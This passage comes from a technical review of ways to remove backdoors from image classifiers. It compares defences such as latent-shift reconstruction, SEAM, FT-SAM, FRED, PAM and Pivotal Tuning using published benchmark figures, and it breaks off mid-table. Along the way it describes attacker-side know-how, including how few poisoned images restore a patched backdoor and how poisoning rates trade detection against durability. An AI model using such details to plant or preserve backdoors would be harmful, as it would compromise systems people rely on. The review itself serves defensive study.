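$$\text{TAC}_{l,i}(x) = f_{l,i}(x + \delta) - f_{l,i}(x)$$

where $f_{l,i}$ is the neuron's activity and $\delta$ is now the attacker's trigger. Averaged over many images, it shows how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. In version A of the four-neuron network, neuron 4 has a TAC of 3 on stop signs and the other neurons have a TAC of 0. A user with no triggered images can't calculate this.

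*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses clean images to estimate how the trigger changes the network's activities, and does so only in the last hidden layer. Wherever the backdoor neurons are, their effects have to pass through this layer to reach the output. After this layer, the network only computes a weighted sum of the activities for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

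For each class $k$, the method finds the smallest shift $s$ in the last hidden layer that would send every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^{\top}(s + \hat{x}_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the layer's activity on image $i$, and $w_j$ is the set of weights for class $j$. Each condition makes class $k$ score at least as high as class $j$ on one image. This is a convex quadratic programme, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as it can in trigger inversion on the pixels. With 43 kinds of road sign and 500 images, each class has 21,000 conditions. These reduce to 42, one for each rival class, because the shift is the same for every image and only the hardest image for each rival matters.

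Iwahana and colleagues reason that the shift should resemble the TAC because triggers are designed to be small but still change the network's answer. The argument from size is not obvious, since a small trigger can have a large effect inside a network, as the white square did in Wang and colleagues' road-sign model. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which Iwahana and colleagues found that the shift for the poisoned class correlated strongly with the real TAC across neurons.

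In the four-neuron network, the smallest shift that brings a clean stop sign to the edge of "speed limit" is −0.3 for neurons 1 and 2 and +0.9 for neurons 3 and 4. This shift would work like the trigger in version A, but it isn't identical. Both raise the quiet neuron, but the shift also raises the digit neuron, which the trigger doesn't affect.

The next step is to find the poisoned class. Training on poisoned data tends to move the boundary of this class closer to the clean images, so its shift should be unusually short. The method scores each class by subtracting the mean shift length from the length of that class's shift and dividing by the standard deviation, then selects a class whose score is below a threshold.

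Finally, the user fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\text{Softmax}(W^{\top}(\hat{x}_i + s_p) + b),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $s_p$ is the shift for the poisoned class, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the final layer, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term trains the network on clean images as usual. The second trains it to give the right label even after the shift. In version A, the shift gives neuron 4 an activity of 0.9, so its weight finally has a gradient, and it points downwards for stop signs. Clean speed limit signs help to hold up the weight on the digit neuron, but nothing holds up the weight on neuron 4.

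Iwahana and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data and tested six attacks on each of three datasets. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% or more to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on road signs and 0.4% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. The worst single result was on CIFAR-10, where the BadNets trigger still worked 10.9% of the time.

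The patch needs more data for some tasks than for others. For road signs, 1% of the training data is roughly 390 images, or nine for each kind of sign. With that much data, the patch still reduced the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, 1% was enough to keep accuracy above 90% on average.

Iwahana and colleagues also used the shift to choose which neurons to prune. On CIFAR-10, this left an average ASR of 46%. Fine-tuning afterwards restored the accuracy but sometimes restored the backdoor too. For the BadNets trigger, the ASR rose from 38% back to 100%. Fine-tuning after pruning is therefore not always as safe as the Fine-Pruning results suggest.

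### Other ways to fine-tune

Ordinary fine-tuning is weak partly because a well-trained network already gets most clean images right, so the loss is small and the weights barely move. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about patch-only defences, which it calls blind unlearning.

SEAM first makes the network forget what it has learned. The user trains it on clean images with random wrong labels until its accuracy is close to guessing, at or below 20% on a ten-class task. This disrupts both the main task and the backdoor. The user then trains on correct labels, which restores the main task but not the backdoor, because nothing in the clean images reactivates it. The main task recovers quickly because most of the damage is in the layers near the output, so the network keeps much of its ability to recognise shapes and textures.

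Forgetting takes very little data, but recovery can take much more. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 0.1% of the training data (50 images) for forgetting and 10% (5,000 images) for recovery. For models from the TrojAI competition, 0.1% of the training data was enough for recovery.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then uses it as a teacher for the original. Its results depend heavily on how the user alters the images during training. Zeng and colleagues found that randomly flipping images helps with CIFAR-10 photographs but can change the meaning of a road sign. With the default alterations, NAD left accuracy below 50% in all their single-trigger road-sign tests.

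FT-SAM uses a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then works out the update from there. This favours weights that still give the right answers after small changes, and tends to suppress the weights that a backdoor relies on. In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 2.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than their own method. But on road signs, the BadNets trigger still worked every time.

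### Patching without clean images

A user may have no validation set, for example because the supplier trained the model on private data. One option is Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which needs only the model's weights. It calculates how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same feature) can react to a change in its input, and removes the most sensitive ones. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that CLP fails when the trigger is a large change to the input, because a backdoor neuron then needn't be very sensitive to react to it.

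CLP can also fail without a user who has no labelled images being able to tell. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' tests, where the trigger was a slight warp of CIFAR-10 images, CLP left a network that classified only 10% of clean images correctly and gave every triggered image the attacker's label. A few dozen labelled images would have been enough to reveal the loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues instead reconstruct substitute images from the infected network and give them to I-BAU. They use a generator, a second network that produces realistic pictures, and search for pictures that the infected network classifies confidently. Some of their reconstructed road signs looked almost perfect, but patching with them left an average ASR more than ten times higher than patching with real images.

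Small changes flipped the network's predictions on these pictures more easily than on real ones. I-BAU's search therefore found those weaknesses instead of the trigger, and trained the network to resist them. The network had never trained on these pictures, so they also produced large gradients with respect to its weights, which reduced its accuracy on clean images. The improved method, FRED, searches for pictures on which the network's prediction is stable under changes to the pixels and to the weights. It worked about as well as using the same number of real images, and sometimes better.

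FRED still depends on clean data indirectly, because someone has to have trained the generator on clean images. If the reconstructed images of the target class contained the trigger, patching with them would train the network to keep its backdoor. Chen and colleagues found no triggers in their reconstructed images and give a theoretical argument for why a generator trained on clean images shouldn't produce them. FRED can also make good use of a little real data. In one comparison, FRED with one real image per class gave a better patch than 20 real images per class without it.

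### How close do these patches come to identifying the trigger?

Wang and colleagues complained that earlier patches offered neither detection nor identification. That complaint applies less to I-BAU and to Iwahana and colleagues' method than to pruning, because those two methods search for something like a trigger as part of the patch.

| Method | What the search finds | Does it name the target label? | Could the user put it on an image? |
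|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that are quiet on clean images | No | No |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Neurons that cause mistakes when disturbed | No, though the mistakes may favour it | No |
| I-BAU | A change to the pixels that causes mistakes on clean images | No | Yes, but a clean model would also give one |
| Iwahana and colleagues | The smallest shift in the last hidden layer for each class | Yes, with a suitable threshold | No |
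| Trigger inversion | The smallest pattern for each label | Yes, with false alarms | Yes |

Zeng and colleagues treat unlearning with a recovered trigger as a special case of their objective, in which the user solves the inner and outer problems separately. The main difference is that trigger inversion searches thoroughly for each label and saves the pattern, while I-BAU searches briefly, uses the result for one update and starts again. A user could save one of these intermediate changes and see which label it favours, but they would have nothing to compare it with, and the search would return some harmful change for a clean network too.

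Iwahana and colleagues do compare classes, and in the main tests their method identified the correct class in all 18 infected models without flagging any of the three clean ones. It would be a useful detector if users knew where to set the threshold. Iwahana and colleagues used −2 for CIFAR-10 and road signs but −3.5 for TinyImageNet, where a threshold of −2 would have flagged the clean model, whose lowest score was −2.45.

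No single threshold could suit every task, because the lowest possible score depends on the number of classes. The score uses the mean and standard deviation, so with $C$ classes it can never be below $-\sqrt{C-1}$. With ten classes, that limit is −3, and a threshold of −3.5 would never flag anything. A user with a new task and no clean model for comparison would have to guess the threshold. The method also assumes a single poisoned class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

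Patching barely depends on identifying the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped that step and trained against the shift of a randomly chosen class each time, the average ASR was still below 5% on all three datasets. Identifying the class mainly protected clean accuracy, which was five points higher on TinyImageNet and almost the same on road signs. *Neural Polarizer*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, leaves the network's weights unchanged and inserts one small extra layer, trained to cancel harmful changes to the input. Instead of relying on a single suspected target, it takes the most likely wrong label for each image as the target and computes a change that pushes the image towards that label.

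A search can be good enough for patching but reveal little about the attack. For example, a list of shifts in the last hidden layer doesn't show the user what to look for, whereas a user who has recovered a white square can look for one on real road signs and in old photographs.

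## How well do patches work, and can the user tell?

Most of the results in the previous section come from researchers testing their own patches, using attacks, datasets and settings they chose. Patches do less well in larger comparisons. A user also can't learn from these comparisons whether a particular patch has worked, because researchers measure success with the attacker's trigger, which the user doesn't have.

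### Many patches under the same conditions

Research groups use different attacks, networks and amounts of data, so their results are hard to compare. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, therefore built a shared toolkit and ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, with four datasets, four kinds of network and five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. For the network and poisoning rate they examined most closely, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of clean accuracy.

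Some combinations did much worse. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) worked well on three of the datasets but poorly on TinyImageNet. Backdoors triggered by a faint picture blended into the image were hard to remove on all four datasets.

Fine-tuning patches often removed a backdoor more easily when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images rather than 5%. To find out why, Wu and colleagues checked how well the infected networks already classified the clean images used for fine-tuning. With 5% poisoning, a network classified 99% of them correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and changed the network less, whereas with 10% poisoning it classified only 92% correctly, and the corrections disturbed the backdoor more.

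Dunnett and colleagues used the same toolkit for a larger study of users who have an infected model and a little clean data. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates into 288 scenarios, and tested 16 patching methods with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. That means 20, 100 or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, and 86, 430 or 4,300 for the 43 kinds of road sign. They repeated each test with ten random selections of images, and ran 122,236 experiments in total.

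Besides the ASR, they measured how much clean accuracy a patch costs and whether the patched network classifies triggered images correctly:

$$\text{accuracy reduction} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{recovery difference} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is clean accuracy and $R_{\text{after}}$ is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly after the patch. The accuracy reduction and the recovery difference are both ideally zero. Suppose that a patch lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 87% and the attack success rate (ASR) to 2%, and that the patched network classifies 63% of triggered images correctly. The accuracy reduction is (90 − 87)/90 = 3.3%, but the recovery difference is (90 − 63)/90 = 30%. The attacker has lost control of the output, but the trigger still causes errors,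 and the network gives some other wrong label to 35% of triggered images.

Dunnett and colleagues compared the newer methods with two early ones, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning on clean images. None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median results, although ANP, CLP and Neural Polarizer came close. Only two fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, did better than plain fine-tuning. Both left a lower median ASR but reduced clean accuracy more. SAU looks for changes to each image that make the original and patched networks give the same wrong answer, then trains the patched network to resist them. I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three measures, although Zeng and colleagues had reported strong results for it.

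The effect of having less clean data depended on the method:

| Method | What happened with fewer clean images |
|---|---|
| ANP | Clean accuracy held up, but the trigger worked more often |
| Neural Polarizer | Clean accuracy fell noticeably, while the ASR changed little |
| FT-SAM and NAD | Clean accuracy fell sharply, and the networks classified fewer triggered images correctly |
| SAU | The same problems as FT-SAM and NAD, but milder |
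| CLP | No effect, because it uses no images |

A user with only two images per class can expect pruning to preserve accuracy better than fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning adjusts far more numbers and so fits the few images too closely. This doesn't mean that pruning removes the backdoor better.

The comparison may slightly favour FT-SAM and SAU. Dunnett and colleagues ran every method with the toolkit's default settings, which may suit these two well because some of the people who built the toolkit also developed them. But some of the same people developed Neural Polarizer, which did no better than Fine-Pruning.

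Medians also hide the worst cases. Several pruning methods had a low median ASR but still failed badly on a number of models, and a user with one model can't tell whether it is one of them. Even against BadNets, the oldest attack in the study, most methods gave very variable results. Attackers can also make such failures more likely. Xu and colleagues found that pruning and fine-tuning stop most existing stealthy attacks, but not an attack they designed to resist such patches.

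A low ASR doesn't always mean that the patched network classifies triggered images correctly, either. Even with FT-SAM and SAU, the recovery difference varied widely between scenarios. Wu and colleagues found that defences mostly restored the correct labels on CIFAR-10 and the road signs, but much less so on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes and therefore more possible wrong labels.

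### From small images to ImageNet

Both studies used small images, at most 64 pixels on each side, as is common in the field. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defences and found that over 73% were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark, which has over a million images.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks and four kinds of network, to test defences on harder datasets. On MNIST, NAD kept clean accuracy above 90% and left an ASR of about 10–18%. The next table gives average results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images. Before any attack or defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

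| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| MetaSift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

Of these four, only NAD and I-BAU are available to a user who has just the model and some clean images. On ImageNet, both reduced the networks' accuracy to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. NAD's ASR of 50% is probably due to about half of the ruined networks giving every image the target label, rather than to surviving backdoors, because Abad and colleagues got the same figure for networks that had never had a backdoor.

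The network patched with I-BAU had an ASR of only 4.4%, but it misclassified more than 98% of clean images, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that a patch worked. Yet Abad and colleagues found that only 39% of defence papers at security conferences report clean accuracy, while about 80% report the ASR. At AI conferences, the shares are about 48% and 65%.

MetaSift did well on ImageNet but badly on CIFAR-100. It also needs access to the training data, because it picks out clean training examples before the network is trained.

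These results may be too pessimistic. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each method's published code, and they accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A collapse in accuracy to 1.7% is at least easy to notice, and a user who saw it would try gentler settings and might end up with a usable network.

### What a validation set can and can't measure

A user can measure clean accuracy before and after the patch, preferably on images not used for patching. A hundred images are enough to reveal a collapse like the ones on ImageNet. Small losses are harder to measure, because with 500 images and a true accuracy of 94%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about two points in either direction. Running the same images through both versions of the network helps, because the user can then count the images that only one version gets right.

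Holding images back leaves fewer for making the patch, and a user with two images per class has almost none to spare. Dunnett and colleagues cite this conflict as one reason tuning a patch is impractical.

As with the original model, a patched model's accuracy on the validation set doesn't directly measure the ASR. Abad and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated the same CIFAR-100 experiments ten times. For most defences, clean accuracy hardly changed between runs, but for more than half of them the ASR fluctuated a lot. A user who ran one of those patches twice could get two networks with nearly the same accuracy but very different ASRs.

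Choosing a patch's settings by accuracy tends to favour patches that change the network too little. The user can see that a gentle patch preserves accuracy but can't see how much of the backdoor it leaves.

### Substitutes for the real trigger

A user who has recovered a trigger can measure how often it still works after the patch. This test is weak when the patch used the same pattern, as the failed pruning of Trojan Square showed. A better test would be to recover several patterns with different methods or starting points, patch with some of them, and test with the rest. But all of them could miss the attacker's trigger.

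Running a detector again is more independent, especially if it doesn't use trigger inversion. A positive result is useful because it suggests that the patch has failed. A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose that the patch leaves a working backdoor in 30% of cases, and that the detector flags 5% of successfully patched models. The probability that a backdoor remains then depends on how many surviving backdoors the detector can find:

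| Share of surviving backdoors that the detector finds | Chance of a backdoor after a negative result | Chance of a backdoor after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 89% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 10% | 29% | 46% |

The user can't assume the top row applies just because the detector found the backdoor before patching. Patching can weaken a backdoor without removing it, and detectors such as MM-BD find weak backdoors less often. Patching may also remove the feature that the detector looks for but leave the backdoor in place. For instance, training the network against small image patches could make it pass a search for such patches while a warped image still triggers the backdoor.

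Another possible substitute uses Wu and Wang's idea of planting a known backdoor. The user plants one in a copy of the model, patches the copy and measures a real ASR, which can show that the patch is too gentle. But Dunnett and colleagues' results vary so much between attacks that success against a planted white square is weak evidence of success against a blended picture, so a user who tries this should plant several kinds of backdoor, including a blended one. The planted backdoors may also be easier to remove than the attacker's, because the network learned them late and briefly.

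All these tests can catch a bad patch, but none can show that the attacker's trigger no longer works. To check that, the user needs a real triggered input, such as a photograph from a past attack.

### How quickly a patched network relearns its backdoor

Even an accurate attack success rate (ASR) may not show whether the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) patched infected networks until the trigger rarely worked, then measured how easily further training restored the backdoor.

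For CIFAR-10, they trained each patched network for five epochs on 1,000 images, all clean except for one to ten that carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The attacker had originally needed far more poisoned images, 2,500 in the experiments below, or 5% of the training set.

The number of triggered images had to be small because any network can learn a backdoor from enough examples. Min and colleagues chose numbers that had little effect on clean networks. With the BadNets trigger, they used five images, because ten would have noticeably raised the attack success rate of a clean network too.

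The table shows the ASR after patching, then an arrow and the ASR after the extra training. The number of triggered images is in brackets. SSBA uses a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the clean-label attack poisons images without changing their labels.

| Network | BadNets (5) | Blended noise (1) | SSBA (10) | Clean-label (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
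| Patched with ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| Patched with I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| Patched with FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| Patched with FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| Patched with BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
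| Patched with the true trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |

FST fine-tunes the network while pushing it to differ from the infected version. BTI-DBF recovers triggers and trains the network against them. For the last row, Min and colleagues fine-tuned the infected network on images with the attacker's own trigger and the correct labels. A real user couldn't do this, but it shows that a patch can withstand the test.

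The networks in the table look much alike immediately after patching. After the extra training, those patched without the true trigger behaved very differently from the clean network. Min and colleagues report that the attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% in networks patched with ANP and 85% in those patched with FST. A clean network learned almost nothing from the triggered images, so the images seem to have reactivated something the patch had left behind.

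Relearning was common but not universal. When Min and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50, the BadNets trigger worked only 18% of the time after I-BAU and the extra training. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the training images, a network patched with ANP hardly relearned the blended trigger. The experiments covered only data-poisoning attacks, so they don't show how well patches work when a supply-chain attacker has shaped the weights.

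Even the patch that uses the true trigger may not remove the whole backdoor. The test measures how easily the network relearns the original trigger, but Abad, Franch and colleagues found that other patterns can still make a network output the target label after this kind of unlearning.

### Why the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues think that most patches leave the network's weights too close to those of the infected network. Once the trigger stops working, further training changes the weights little, so a small change to them can restore the backdoor.

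To test this, they mixed the weights of the infected network, $W_0$, with those of the patched network, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

This is the infected network at $t=0$ and the patched one at $t=1$. They measured how often the trigger worked at values of $t$ in between.

The four-neuron network from the previous section shows what such a test can reveal. In version A, neuron 4 carries the backdoor with a weight of $w_4 = 3$. A triggered stop sign gets a score of $3w_4 - 6$, so the backdoor works whenever $w_4$ is above 2. Suppose one patch lowers the weight to 1 and another lowers it to −3. The trigger fails in both patched networks, and both classify clean images exactly as before, because neuron 4 outputs 0 on those images.

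But the two patches differ along the path. With the patch that stops at 1, the backdoor works in any mixture that is more than half infected, while with the patch that goes to −3, the mixture must be more than five-sixths infected. Relearning the backdoor means raising the weight by 1 after the first patch and by 5 after the second.

The real networks behaved similarly. For the patch with the true trigger, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the infected network supplied more than 80% of the mixture. For the other patches, it tended to rise above 20% once the infected network supplied more than half.

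Patches that use the true trigger could differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that closeness causes relearning. A more direct test is to push a patched network further along the path and see whether it resists relearning better.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues built a patch that does this, called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It uses triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, pasted onto clean images with the correct labels, along with ordinary clean images. At each training step, PAM temporarily moves the weights part of the way back towards the infected network, works out which change would reduce the errors there, and applies that change to the current weights. Formally, it minimises the average of

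$$L\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|};\; x\right),\, y\right)$$

over these images $x$ and their correct labels $y$. $L$ is the usual loss, $W$ is the current set of weights, and $\rho$ is the length of the step back.

Suppose patching has already lowered $w_4$ to 1 in the four-neuron network. The triggered stop sign now scores −3, which is correct, so ordinary training has little left to fix. If PAM steps the weight back to 2.5, the sign scores +1.5 and the network misclassifies it. The correction for that mistake pushes the weight down, and PAM applies it starting from 1, so the weight keeps falling after the trigger has stopped working.

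In the CIFAR-10 experiments with the same network and poisoning rate as in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after the extra training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The small rise in ASR supports the explanation based on closeness. Min and colleagues also tried combining the recovered triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, as in FT-SAM, which doesn't step specifically towards the infected network. Those networks had an ASR of 92% or more after the extra training, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

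PAM did less well on TinyImageNet. The average ASR after the extra training was 7.5%, although Min and colleagues' summary gives an average below 4.5% for all three of their datasets. The ASR for SSBA was 14.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about five points.

The user also has to choose $\rho$. Min and colleagues set it separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a user who doesn't know the attack can't do. Their results for the blended trigger show how much the choice matters:

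| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy | ASR after PAM | ASR after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A user could see only the accuracy column, and choosing the most accurate network would mean choosing the worst patch. Min and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable accuracy, such as 92%, and choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above it. By taking the largest such value, a user gives up some accuracy for a stronger patch and doesn't need to know the ASR. The approach seems sensible for other patches too, provided that stronger settings remove more of the backdoor, but with ANP a more thorough search sometimes removed less.

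PAM still depends on the recovered trigger. If trigger inversion finds a pattern unrelated to the backdoor, stepping back towards the infected network won't expose the mistakes the backdoor causes.

### Does relearning matter in practice?

An attacker who can retrain the patched network could plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues accept that changing the weights is unrealistic for many attackers, but they report that attackers can also reactivate backdoors in patched networks using only queries.

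The attacker may not need to do the retraining, because users often fine-tune their own models. A road-sign reader might need training on new signs or on images from a new camera. If the new images come from the same source as the original poison, a few may carry the trigger and the attacker's label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, triggered images made up at most 1% of the extra training set, and a single one restored the blended trigger in some networks. A user who patches a model should therefore check later training data at least as carefully as before.

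Fine-tuning on clean images can also be risky, since it fully restored the backdoor in one of Iwahana and colleagues' pruned networks. Test results may therefore no longer apply after an update, so the user should repeat the test each time the weights change.

A user who has recovered the trigger could try a version of Min and colleagues' test on a copy of the patched model. They would add the trigger to a few images, give those images the target label, mix them with clean ones, and train the copy briefly. They could repeat this on a fresh copy with a made-up pattern of similar size. If the network learns the recovered trigger much faster than the made-up one, the patch has probably left part of the backdoor in place.

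Mixing the infected and patched weights takes even less computation, because it needs no training and the user already has both sets. With a good patch, the recovered trigger should stay ineffective until the mixture consists mostly of infected weights. Min and colleagues didn't evaluate either method as a test for users, and both depend on how well the recovered trigger matches the real one. A bad result would still be a good reason to patch again with stronger settings.

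## Should a user patch a model in which no backdoor has been found?

When a detector finds nothing, the user can trust the result or patch the model anyway. Patching anyway makes sense if it does little harm to a clean model and stops enough of the backdoors that detectors miss.

When Wang and colleagues patched labels that had been wrongly flagged as infected, clean accuracy fell by less than one point, which is some evidence that unnecessary patching does little harm. They also infected all 43 labels of a road-sign model and patched every one, which reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A user could patch every label without first detecting a backdoor, because trigger inversion returns a pattern for every label.

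Other patches can do more damage. I-BAU lowered accuracy by eight points when given 100 clean images, and some patches with default settings reduced ImageNet networks to chance accuracy. But users can keep a copy of the original model, measure clean accuracy after patching, and go back to the original if accuracy has dropped too far.

### When is it worth patching every model?

The organisation from the earlier example has downloaded 1,000 models, 1% of them infected, and its detector flags 90% of infected models and 5% of clean ones. Suppose a patch lowers clean accuracy by one point and leaves an ASR of 5%. Let $L$ be the harm that a fully working backdoor does, measured in accuracy points. If $L$ is 200, leaving a working backdoor in one model is as bad as losing one point of accuracy in each of 200 models.

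The average cost per model is then

$$\text{patch none: } 0.01L \qquad \text{patch flagged: } 0.0585 + 0.00145L \qquad \text{patch all: } 1 + 0.0005L$$

The detector flags 5.85% of the models, so patching only those means an average loss of 0.0585 points. The 0.00145 is the sum of 0.001 from the one model in 1,000 with a backdoor that the detector missed and 0.00045 from the nine in 1,000 with a patched backdoor that still works 5% of the time.

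| Harm of a working backdoor ($L$) | Patch none | Patch flagged models | Patch all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 14.56 | 6.00 |

Patching the flagged models is better than doing nothing once $L$ exceeds about 7. Patching every model becomes the best policy only when $L$ exceeds about 990, because the detector passes about 940 models and only one of them has a backdoor. Patching those models gives up a total of about 940 points of accuracy to remove 95% of the harm from one backdoor.

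If each model reads 10,000 road signs a day, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 extra mistakes a day. At the threshold, a single working backdoor would have to be as bad as 99,000 ordinary mistakes a day. That is hard to believe for software that sorts archived photographs, but more plausible for a car, where most ordinary mistakes are harmless and an attacker can choose when to trigger one.

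The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Patch all models once $L$ exceeds about |
|---|---|
| No change | 990 |
| The patch costs 0.1 points | 99 |
| The patch leaves an ASR of 50% | 1,880 |
| The detector finds only 13% of infected models | 115 |
| The detector is no better than chance | 105 |
| Half of the models are infected | 11 |

Neural Cleanse achieved a detection rate of 13% against the stealthy attack that Xu and colleagues designed. A user with a specific reason to suspect a backdoor, as in the last row, should probably patch even after a negative test.

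The calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to the ASR. This is wrong if the attacker can keep trying. A trigger that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, which would raise the threshold in the original example to about 2,600.

Another assumption is that the patch works equally well on backdoors the detector found and those it missed. Experiments have tested this, and the results depend on who the attacker is.

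### Backdoors that are harder to detect can be easier to remove

Lukas and Kerschbaum studied data-poisoning attackers, who have to decide how many images to poison. Poisoning more images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

The measure of detection was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen infected model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The trigger was a tiny picture of an apple.

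| Training set | Poisoned images | ASR | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Removing the backdoor reduced clean accuracy more when the model had been trained on more poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the loss was about one point with 10 poisoned images and nearly two with 2,000.

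If this pattern holds generally, the backdoors that a detector misses are mostly ones that a patch can remove easily, which is a reason to patch pre-emptively. But these backdoors also tend to work less often, so leaving them in place does less harm.

The trade-off is weaker on CIFAR-10 than the summary suggests. Detection hardly improved beyond around 20 poisoned images, the point at which the trigger worked nearly every time. An attacker could therefore add more poisoned images to make the backdoor more durable, with little extra risk of discovery. The experiments also varied mainly the number of poisoned images, and Lukas and Kerschbaum acknowledge that they learned little about how the trigger's size, position or complexity affects the result.

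### Pivotal Tuning

The patch in these experiments, Pivotal Tuning, starts with two copies of the suspect network. One copy, the pivot, stays frozen as a reference. The user trains the other on clean images to give the same answers as the pivot but represent the classes differently inside the network.

For each class $i$, let $C_i$ be the average internal activity that clean images of the class produce in the frozen copy, and $\hat C_i$ the same average in the copy under training. The method adds up, over all pairs of classes,

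$$R = \sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(C_i - C_j,\; \hat C_i - \hat C_j\big) + \cos\big(\hat C_i,\, \hat C_j\big)\Big]$$

and trains the second copy to minimise

$$\ell + \lambda_S R + \lambda_P \,\|\theta_0 - \theta\|$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on clean images, $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the frozen and trained copies, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. The first cosine compares the direction from one class to another in the two copies. It is 1 at the start, when the copies are identical, and 0 when the two directions are at right angles. The second cosine pushes the classes apart within the new network. The last term keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$, which protects clean accuracy.

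The training moves clean images to new places in the network's internal space. It uses no triggered images, so Lukas and Kerschbaum expect those to stay roughly where they were, which is now far from the target class. They argue that this works against data poisoning because the attacker controls what the network learns but not which weights store it.

Each patch was stopped before it reduced clean accuracy by more than two points, and a model counted as repaired if its attack success rate (ASR) was 5% or less. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 when the defender had 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. The adaptive attacks give the attacker's label to only some of the poisoned images.

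| Attack | Before patching | Pivotal Tuning | Fine-tuning with weight decay | Fine-Pruning | Unlearning a recovered trigger |
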